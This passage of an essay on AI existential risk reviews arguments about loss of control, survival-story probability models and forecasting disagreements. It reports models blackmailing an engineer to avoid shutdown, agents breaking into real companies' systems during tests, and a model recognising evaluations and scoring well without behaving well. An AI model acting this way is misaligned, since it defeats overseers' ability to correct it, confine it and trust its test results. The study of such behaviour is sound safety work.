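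An optimist also can't use the objection to dismiss concern altogether. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for extinction is unsound, but they are still concerned about risk. They say that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage, and that the existential risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### The view that AI can remain a tool

Other critics expect capable AI to remain a tool and doubt that it will have dangerous goals of its own. Experts surveyed about AI's risks also disagree about whether AI is better understood as a tool or an agent.

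Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known defender of the tool view. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans want to survive and compete because evolution favoured ancestors who did. AI systems have no such history, so they won't have these drives unless somebody builds them in. LeCun has since advocated systems that can act only to meet the objectives their engineers set, including limits on what they may do. Such a system might remain subordinate even if it were more intelligent than its owner.

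LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power is close to the orthogonality thesis. He disagrees with worried researchers mainly about instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee machine is a problem for his position because it has no survival instinct, yet it avoids being switched off since that would stop it from getting the coffee. LeCun can reply that sensible engineers would add an objective that forbids interfering with the off switch, and would correct their mistakes as they found them. The dispute is then about whether engineers can specify such limits well enough, and whether everyone who builds a capable system will bother to do so. Even if they do, these limits wouldn't prevent people from misusing the systems.

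Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that instrumental convergence is itself reassuring. AI systems depend on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. A superintelligence would presumably know this and try to preserve humanity, just as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Before it could do without us, people would have to automate the whole supply chain. That would take a long time, and we could intervene at each major step.

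The opportunities to intervene are the stronger part of this argument. An AI system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to obey them. This dependence also lasts only until machines can do the work, which many capability optimists expect to happen. Someone who forecasts automated laboratories and factories can't also assume that AI will always need human workers.

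Grace raises a different doubt, about how relentlessly a useful system has to pursue its goals. She imagines a scale that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system at the far end that would upgrade your house, influence your culture and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. The fear of a takeover is most convincing for systems near the far end. No physical system can reach it, because working out the best possible action in every situation would take too much computation. Grace thinks many useful systems could stay well short of it. For example, a household robot might consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy.

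Customers want systems that can take an objective and work out the steps, which favours agents. But if relentless agents do damage whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrongly, customers have a reason to prefer something milder. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. People may also distrust agents whose values they can't check, and give important work to humans with good AI tools instead. Grace still expects customers to choose more agentic systems than is best for society, because some of the harm will fall on other people.

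Some theorists expect systems to become more relentless on their own, because an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace answers that an attempt to fix the inconsistency may not work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears, but also prefers pears to apples. If it then decides that oranges and pears are equally good, its preferences are still circular.

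An AI system's goals may also be too short-term to justify a takeover. A player who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time accumulating resources. Few customers want a system to plan a hundred years ahead, and it isn't clear that training for short-term goals would produce long-term ones. Grace also doubts that slight errors in copying human values would be disastrous. Image models trained on photographs of faces rarely leave out the nose, although a child drawing from memory might. A system that learns values from many examples may likewise make small errors rather than omit something essential.

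Grace suggested in 2022 that people might mostly choose tools over agents, but customers already want agents. Her point about relentlessness has held up better, because today's agents usually do the task and stop, and none is amassing resources on a large scale. But an agent can be far from the extreme end of Grace's scale and still break into somebody's computers.

### From boat races to break-ins

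In 2023 there was plenty of evidence that AI systems could satisfy the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an OpenAI system trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The system learned to score best by going round in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and never finishing the race. Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes.

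One experiment in her review comes close to testing whether ability itself makes control harder. Researchers gave learning systems a badly specified goal, and the more capable systems strayed further from what the researchers had intended, sometimes very suddenly. Greater ability worsened the effects of a mistake that was already in the goal.

More worrying behaviour appeared in 2025, when Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model instructed to serve American interests. The model reasoned that it couldn't serve those interests once decommissioned, and decided to use its knowledge of the engineer's affair. This is almost the same reasoning as the coffee machine's. But the researchers had designed the scenario to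 tempt the model, so the result is better evidence of what models can do under pressure than of how often they would do it.

In 2026, some AI models entered real organisations' systems during tests. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that many agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated and joined in. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

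People disagree about how much the models are to blame. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints, including that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back. Anthropic's own assessment was harsher, judging that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

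The misconfiguration matters because it allowed models that were supposed to be hacking one target to hack another. But a conscientious human tester who saw signs that the target was real would have stopped to check. The models' behaviour looks more like indifference than hostility, and it falls far short of a takeover. It still fits the definition of loss of control, since the models acted against the intentions of the people responsible for them. They broke in because they were capable enough to do so, whereas a weaker model could have been just as reckless without getting past the login page.

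### What training can change

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's earlier models had resorted to blackmail mainly because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When a model had to act on its own, using software tools, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

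The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved. The rates below are averages over three tests in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
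| Similar examples that also show good ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Good advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour helped only a little, and showing it the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. The advice conversations are the most encouraging case, because the training carried over from them to a very different situation. In those conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the AI had nothing to gain by misbehaving. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about admirable AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later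 training by trial and error.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models with identical final training can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. In one example, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the researchers trained two copies of a model to express the same preferences about cheese. One had already been trained on documents that explained those preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. The first became more pro-American on policy questions, while the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion. When one open model faced shutdown, the same method reduced its rate of harmful behaviour from 54% to 7%, though the team had not tested whether the improvement would survive training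 by trial and error.

These experiments greatly changed the models' behaviour without making the models much more or less capable. They are a small practical demonstration of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that the same level of ability can go with different values. If the thesis is right, greater ability guarantees neither good values nor bad ones.

Results like these have made some researchers less worried. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because models improve gradually and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Others, including the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, still fear there won't be enough time to learn this way.

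Learning from mistakes requires noticing them, and the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how developers can miss them. Anthropic trained it on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader training. Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of models, attributes the model's 0% score on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations to this. Here greater ability does make control harder, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for the test, and its score is then poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

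Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Their more encouraging results show that some training can carry over widely, but don't establish that training usually does. They used mostly older and smaller models, and say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models become more capable.

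An optimist can therefore reasonably reject the claim that capable AI will naturally turn against people. It is harder to be confident that training will keep up, because the faults that remain in more capable models do more damage and are more difficult to find. The best hope may be that capable AI will also help find them. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, a German article from 2026, describes an Anthropic system that searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and kept the ones that worked. It improved models' scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour without making them less capable. But the system chose its methods by those scores, and a model that recognises a benchmark can score well without behaving well elsewhere.

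## How large a risk remains for someone who expects powerful AI

An optimist who doubts that training will keep up could still put the risk anywhere from one in a million to nine in ten. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne propose a way to calculate it in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They list the ways humanity could survive very capable AI, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and multiply the probabilities.

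### Four ways to survive

The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. We survive if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
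- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful systems do have that goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of protection has holes, and disaster happens only if the holes in all the layers line up.

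Cappelen and colleagues think each layer has serious weaknesses. Some researchers expect AI progress to plateau because language models can't learn to plan just by getting larger, or because developers will run out of human text to train them on. AI agents now carry out long tasks, which has weakened the first reason. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles might last for decades but are less likely to last for millennia. They add that AI may not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons might be enough.

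A ban would require worldwide agreement, but each country would gain by continuing while the others stopped. A bad accident might produce that agreement. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island badly set back American nuclear power even though it injured no one. But no such reaction has held back a technology for as long as a thousand years.

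Alignment, as the paper defines it, requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy us. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics would qualify. But companies would have little use for such a system and would go on to build something they could profit from. Cappelen and colleagues also expect AI systems to compete with people for resources and to resist human control.

Oversight relies on things that can fail, such as off switches and human supervisors. AI could help improve safeguards, but some dangerous abilities would probably still arrive before the safeguards against them. Developers with a perfectly safe system would also be tempted to give up a little control for much more power.

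### Five profiles

The probability of destruction is the product of four numbers:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no technical plateau and no ban) × P(oversight fails, given no technical plateau, no ban, and failed alignment).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They work through five imaginary people, who differ in how likely they think each layer is to succeed once the earlier ones have failed:

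| Profile | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

For the alignment fan, for example, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

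Disagreements about each layer grow when the probabilities of failure are multiplied. The pessimist thinks each of the four layers is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561, times as high. Cappelen and colleagues find weaknesses in every layer, so they consider the strong optimist overconfident and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so.

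These figures are too low for many capability optimists. Someone who is sure that science will allow AI to become extremely powerful can't rely on a technical plateau, so the first number in the calculation becomes 1. Someone who is sure that people will actually build such AI can't rely on a ban either, which leaves only alignment and oversight:

| Profile | All four layers | No technical plateau | No technical plateau and no ban |
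|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 24% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.88% | 50.4% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 65.61% | 72.9% | 81% |

The last column shows the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if people build extremely powerful AI. Ruling out both plateaus multiplies the strong optimist's risk by a hundred but hardly changes the pessimist's, because the pessimist never expected the plateaus to help. So expecting extremely powerful AI raises the risk estimate most for people who were relying on it never being built.

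Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point with an example. To keep the total risk at or below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must think alignment or oversight is at least 75% likely to succeed. Someone who gives the plateaus no chance must raise that 75% to 95%. If alignment and oversight are equally likely to succeed, that requires about a 78% chance that alignment succeeds and about a 78% chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails.

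### What the percentages measure

Expecting transformative AI is a weaker claim than the paper's first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful. AI could bring about another industrial revolution through scientific research and still be unable to destroy humanity. Suppose someone is certain that AI will be transformative but thinks there is only an even chance that it will become extremely powerful in the paper's sense. If they otherwise agree with the alignment fan, their risk estimate is half of 24%, or 12%. The alignment fan's estimate was higher, at 21.6%, because they thought a technical plateau was unlikely. Someone who expects powerful AI would find it harder to justify this reduction, since human-level systems might be dangerous enough if there were millions of them.

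The percentages also cover a few thousand years. A constant risk of one in 10,000 per year adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years, but only 0.3% over the next 30. Cappelen and colleagues say their challenges to the four stories apply to shorter periods too, but some of the challenges are much weaker there. Most people would consider a ban that lasted a century a great success, even though it would be a failure by the paper's standard. An optimist thinking about the next few decades can therefore reasonably give bans and oversight better odds than the paper does.

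The 24% chance of destruction includes outcomes in which people survive. The paper counts extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. It doesn't count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

The model suits loss of control better than misuse, because an obedient AI system could still help a terrorist. In the paper, oversight involves looking for destructive goals in AI systems, not in people. Someone who worries mainly about misuse should add a layer to the model for defences such as vaccines and software fixes.

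### Layers that fail together

Having many safeguards reduces risk much less if the same thing could defeat all of them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if whatever defeats one defeats them all. In the second case, nine of the ten add nothing. They also examine seven real alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. For example, companies might reject any technique that made their products perform worse.

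*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) applies this worry to the survival stories. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment fails, some of the best methods of oversight will fail too. Grossi supposes that each of the four layers seems to have a 50% chance of working, but half of oversight's chance depends on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight is only 25% likely to succeed, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. If a third of oversight's chance depends on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the risk is about 10.4%.

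Cappelen and colleagues don't discuss this objection in their published replies to critics. But their formula already uses the probability that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed, so Grossi's calculation doesn't show that the formula is wrong. It does show how easily someone could enter the wrong number by estimating how well oversight would work in general.

Attempts to secure one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines a ban that stops most AI research but fails to prevent powerful AI, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling it. Cappelen and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. They want campaigners to be ready to use an accident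 to press for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should allow accidents.

Some safety researchers have abandoned the Swiss cheese model partly because of such interactions. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), that model treats failures as random, whereas the real dangers depend on how the parts of a system fit together.

### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues say their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticising stories about its destruction. But the shift depends partly on treating destruction as the default. Rory Svarc of Arb Research complains in *Defending Alignment* that they seem to assume a path to destruction which alignment techniques then have to block. Dung (2025) is more balanced, concluding in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that neither side should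 be confident until it has given strong arguments.

Dung also points out that a list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems, none of them aligned with human goals, might stop each other from taking over. Each missing story is another way to survive, so an estimate that leaves some out is an upper bound on the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, in which many AI systems keep each other in check. They are unsure how much it would help. Aligned and misaligned systems might bargain and divide the world's resources, leaving humanity with a share, but they might also fight, or the misaligned ones might be stronger. They address stories nobody has thought of by comparing their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter,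 you have probably covered most of the reasons the friend might stay away.

The comparison is not very reassuring, because people have been to many parties but have never dealt with extremely powerful AI. Grossi shows how much the unknown stories could matter. Adding one layer with an even chance of success halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.125%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk falls to 0.39% instead, and nobody has a principled way to choose between these figures.

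The more traditional approach lists what has to happen for a disaster. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, used six steps: (1) powerful AI agents become possible and affordable by 2070; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) this grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it, and got about 5%. A year later, he raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. Someone already certain of the first two steps should assign a higher figure than Carlsmith would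 on the same evidence. If those two steps together had a 50% chance, for instance, treating them as certain would turn 5% into 10%.

Dung calls estimates like Carlsmith's lower bounds, because a chain of steps leaves out every other route to disaster, including misuse. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, rather than reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely, may bias people towards low estimates. Dung suggests using both methods to find a range, and treating a lower bound above the upper bound as a sign of a mistake. But Carlsmith's figure covers one kind of disaster up to 2070, while the survival stories cover several kinds over thousands of years. The comparison can reveal a mistake only if both estimates cover the same outcome and period.

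### Conflict that stops short of destruction

Svarc's main objection is that conflict with AI need not lead to destruction. Nation states have conflicting goals and often fight, yet they have not destroyed humanity. AI systems might want limited power, like a father who needs some to look after his children but doesn't want as much as he can get. According to Svarc, anyone arguing that alignment is likely to fail would have to show that seizing power is the best way for a wide range of AI systems to get what they want overall, even if it means destroying humanity.

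In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Carlsmith's step about seeking power. He writes that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the usual examples of misaligned AI, such as a game-playing system that collects keys instead of opening chests, show nothing close to the extreme indifference that a catastrophe would require.

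Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to Svarc's objection. They reply that they claimed only that the strong optimist is too confident in alignment, not that alignment was very unlikely to succeed. They also doubt that the comparison with nation states holds over thousands of years. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works when each side can badly hurt the other. Humanity might have no way to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. Besides, nation states could cause human extinction over such a long period. Cappelen and colleagues add that conflict would be more likely if people treated AI systems very badly, for example by constantly destroying and replacing them.

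These objections are good reasons to put the chance of alignment well above the pessimist's 10%, but they don't justify putting it at 90%, let alone treating the risk as negligible. An unconcerned optimist has to show that destructive conflict is very improbable, which is much harder than showing that it isn't inevitable.

### Risks that build up slowly

The model's four questions suggest a world that is safe until a dangerous AI arrives. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), however, distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by AI, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock brings it down. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh draws on this distinction in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), and compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks gradually reduce their reserves,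 nothing goes wrong for years because they can borrow from each other, and then one event exposes them all. If AI weakens society in this way, a technical plateau might not save us, because the systems that do the damage need not be very powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time span already covers this. If weak AI systems caused extinction over several centuries, they would have been powerful enough to threaten humanity, so by definition no technical plateau would have occurred. This keeps the model consistent, but it means a plateau requires more than science stopping short of superintelligence. Anyone who thought that was enough should lower their estimate of the probability of a plateau.

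Vredenburgh also thinks the paper should count a future in which people survive but have very low welfare. Cappelen and colleagues agree that their definition leaves this out, but doubt that including it would change the total much, because AI systems that wanted our resources badly enough to leave us with almost nothing would probably take the rest too.

Slow risks create a problem for decision-makers as well. Under a common version of the precautionary principle, we should avoid any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. If each new AI model adds only a tiny amount of risk, the principle never applies to the next one, even if it would apply to the whole series. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every decision to go ahead makes later models harder to refuse, because society comes to depend on AI, so part of the later risk should be counted as a risk of the earlier decision.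 They concede that in practice it would be hard to tell when the total had become too high.

### When a risk is large enough to act on

An action is worth taking if

p × L × r > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the action would remove, and C is what the action would cost, including any benefits it delays.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million expected deaths, an average over 999 cases in 1,000 where nobody dies and one where everyone does. An action that removed 1% of the risk would prevent 80,000 expected deaths. If people are willing to spend $1 million to save a life, the action would be worth up to $80 billion.

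The same risk doesn't justify every precaution. Suppose that powerful AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, and that a one-year delay would halve a 0.1% risk of extinction. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the delay would prevent 4 million expected deaths from extinction, but 6 million people whom AI would have saved would die, so the delay isn't worth it. If the risk were 1%, halving it would prevent 40 million expected deaths, and the delay would be well worth it. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI therefore has a good reason to oppose some precautions that would sacrifice a lot of those benefits, but not to oppose ones that would sacrifice little, such as finding out more about the risk.

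Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can estimate p. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, but they can learn little from past animal extinctions or industrial revolutions about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. Specialists also acknowledge the difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that the structure of the scenarios and the key numbers are disputed, and that existing analyses are hard to use for setting thresholds.

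This objection is strongest against expensive policies whose value depends on the exact probability. Cheaper policies can be worthwhile even if the estimate is far off. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, removing 1% of that risk would still prevent 800 expected deaths and be worth up to $800 million. People who do nothing because the probability is unknown are also relying on an estimate, since they are treating the risk as too small to act on.

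In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He gives the example of emergency departments, which investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Like Bengio, Price therefore puts the burden of proof on people who want to set aside the risk of extinction.

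Price also suggests using the rate of serious accidents on commercial airlines, roughly one in every 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten our species. This is debatable as a safety target, partly because flights are repeated and the transition to powerful AI may happen only once. It also ignores what we would lose by not building the technology. But a risk can deserve attention even if accepting it would be reasonable, and a 0.1% risk is 10,000 times Price's limit.

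### The objection from tiny probabilities

If only p × L matters, a large enough loss can justify action however unlikely it is. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says, without evidence, that he will otherwise cause the deaths of more people than you can imagine. However unlikely you think this is, he can name a number of deaths large enough that p × L favors handing over the wallet. Most people think you should keep it, which suggests that tiny probabilities of vast losses should not determine what we do.

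Another good reason to think so is that nobody can distinguish evidence from noise at one in a trillion, and it is just as easy to invent a tiny chance that handing over the wallet will cause the disaster. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he says the probabilities are far from tiny for AI, which is also Bengio's answer to the comparison with Pascal's wager.

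There is no exact point at which a probability becomes too small to count, but 0.1% is far too large to ignore. People regularly take precautions against risks of one in 10,000, and the safety of commercial flying depends on taking even smaller ones seriously. The objection becomes much more persuasive at around one in a billion or below, especially if nothing supports the estimate except the size of the loss. At one in a billion, the expected loss among people alive today is eight deaths, so only very cheap precautions would be worth taking anyway. Such a small probability gives a large expected loss only if we count people who might live in the future. If there could be 10<sup>16</sup> of them, for example, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10,000 lives. The objection applies to arguments for concern that depend on this calculation, but not to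 one that starts from a 0.1% risk to people already alive.

The objection is stronger when applied to what one person can do. A researcher or donor might reduce the chance of extinction by only one in 100 million, even if the total risk is several per cent. That would still prevent 80 deaths in expectation, but the person would almost certainly make no difference. Yet if a million people could each reduce the risk by that much, together they would reduce it by one percentage point. If each of them dismissed their own contribution as too small to count, none of them would act, even though none of them thinks the total risk is small.

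*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* notes that when philosophers confidently dismiss the risk from AI, it is often unclear whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Appealing to Pascal's mugging requires remarkable confidence in the remaining protections, which are only alignment and oversight if people are certain to build extremely powerful AI. To bring the risk down to one in a billion, each could fail only about once in 32,000 cases, and oversight would have to be that reliable even after alignment had failed. The optimist would also need to be almost certain that this reasoning contained no mistake. For comparison, before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100.

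## What people who expect powerful AI believe about its risks

People who expect powerful AI give estimates of its risk that differ by at least a factor of a thousand, which is how much NASA's managers and engineers differed about the risk of the space shuttle failing. If expecting powerful AI determined how risky people thought it was, their estimates would be similar.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

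The most careful comparison comes from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for subject specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other.

The institute then tried to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

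For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants made forecasts, argued in an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

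All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

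The sceptical and concerned groups hardly differed about how capable AI would become. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

If only powerful AI could cause such a catastrophe, dividing the two forecasts gives a rough conditional risk for each group:

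- Sceptics: 0.12% / 0.90 = about 0.13%
- Concerned participants: 20% / 0.88 = about 23%

These figures are only illustrative, because the two medians in each calculation may come from different people, and dividing one median by another doesn't usually give the median of everyone's own conditional risk. Weaker AI might also cause a catastrophe. But both divisors are close to 1, so the concerned group's figure is roughly 170 times the sceptics' both before and after the division. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century therefore explains essentially none of the gap between the groups.

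The institute chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how common either view is. But the project does show that someone can expect powerful AI, study the arguments for worrying about it and still put the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, and by the end each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments.

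A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that when the sceptics summarised the concerned participants' case, they left out its first argument, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100. So the groups disagreed about what would happen by default, as do people who list ways humanity could survive and people who list the steps to disaster.

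### What divided them

Rosenberg and colleagues found four main sources of disagreement: how long it will take AI to far surpass humans, whether AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

The two groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant predicted 2045. The median sceptic predicted 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected many important tasks to keep needing people, as driving has, and thought AI would struggle to control physical resources without much better robots. The concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act through computer networks or through people it had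 bribed or blackmailed.

Their forecasts for particular outcomes show how much of the dispute was about AI systems' goals:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being | 2% | 4% |

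The concerned group thought AI intentionally causing extinction was 600 times as likely as the sceptics did, but extinction through misuse only about 17 times as likely. The sceptics considered misuse the most likely of the three routes to extinction, and they thought it more likely than the concerned group did that misuse would make life much worse. People who expect powerful AI may therefore be easier to persuade about dangerous uses than about loss of control.

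On goals, the sceptics mainly argued that an AI system could have any of a vast number, and that wiping out humanity would serve few of them. One observed that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants answered with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can lead AI systems to seek the same things, such as resources. This doesn't require an AI system to hate people.

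The difficulty of killing everyone explains a smaller part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1%, and the median concerned participant said 32%. The sceptics' figure is about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, which fits their argument that people in remote places would probably survive. But the two groups still disagreed widely about a disaster that could leave billions of survivors.

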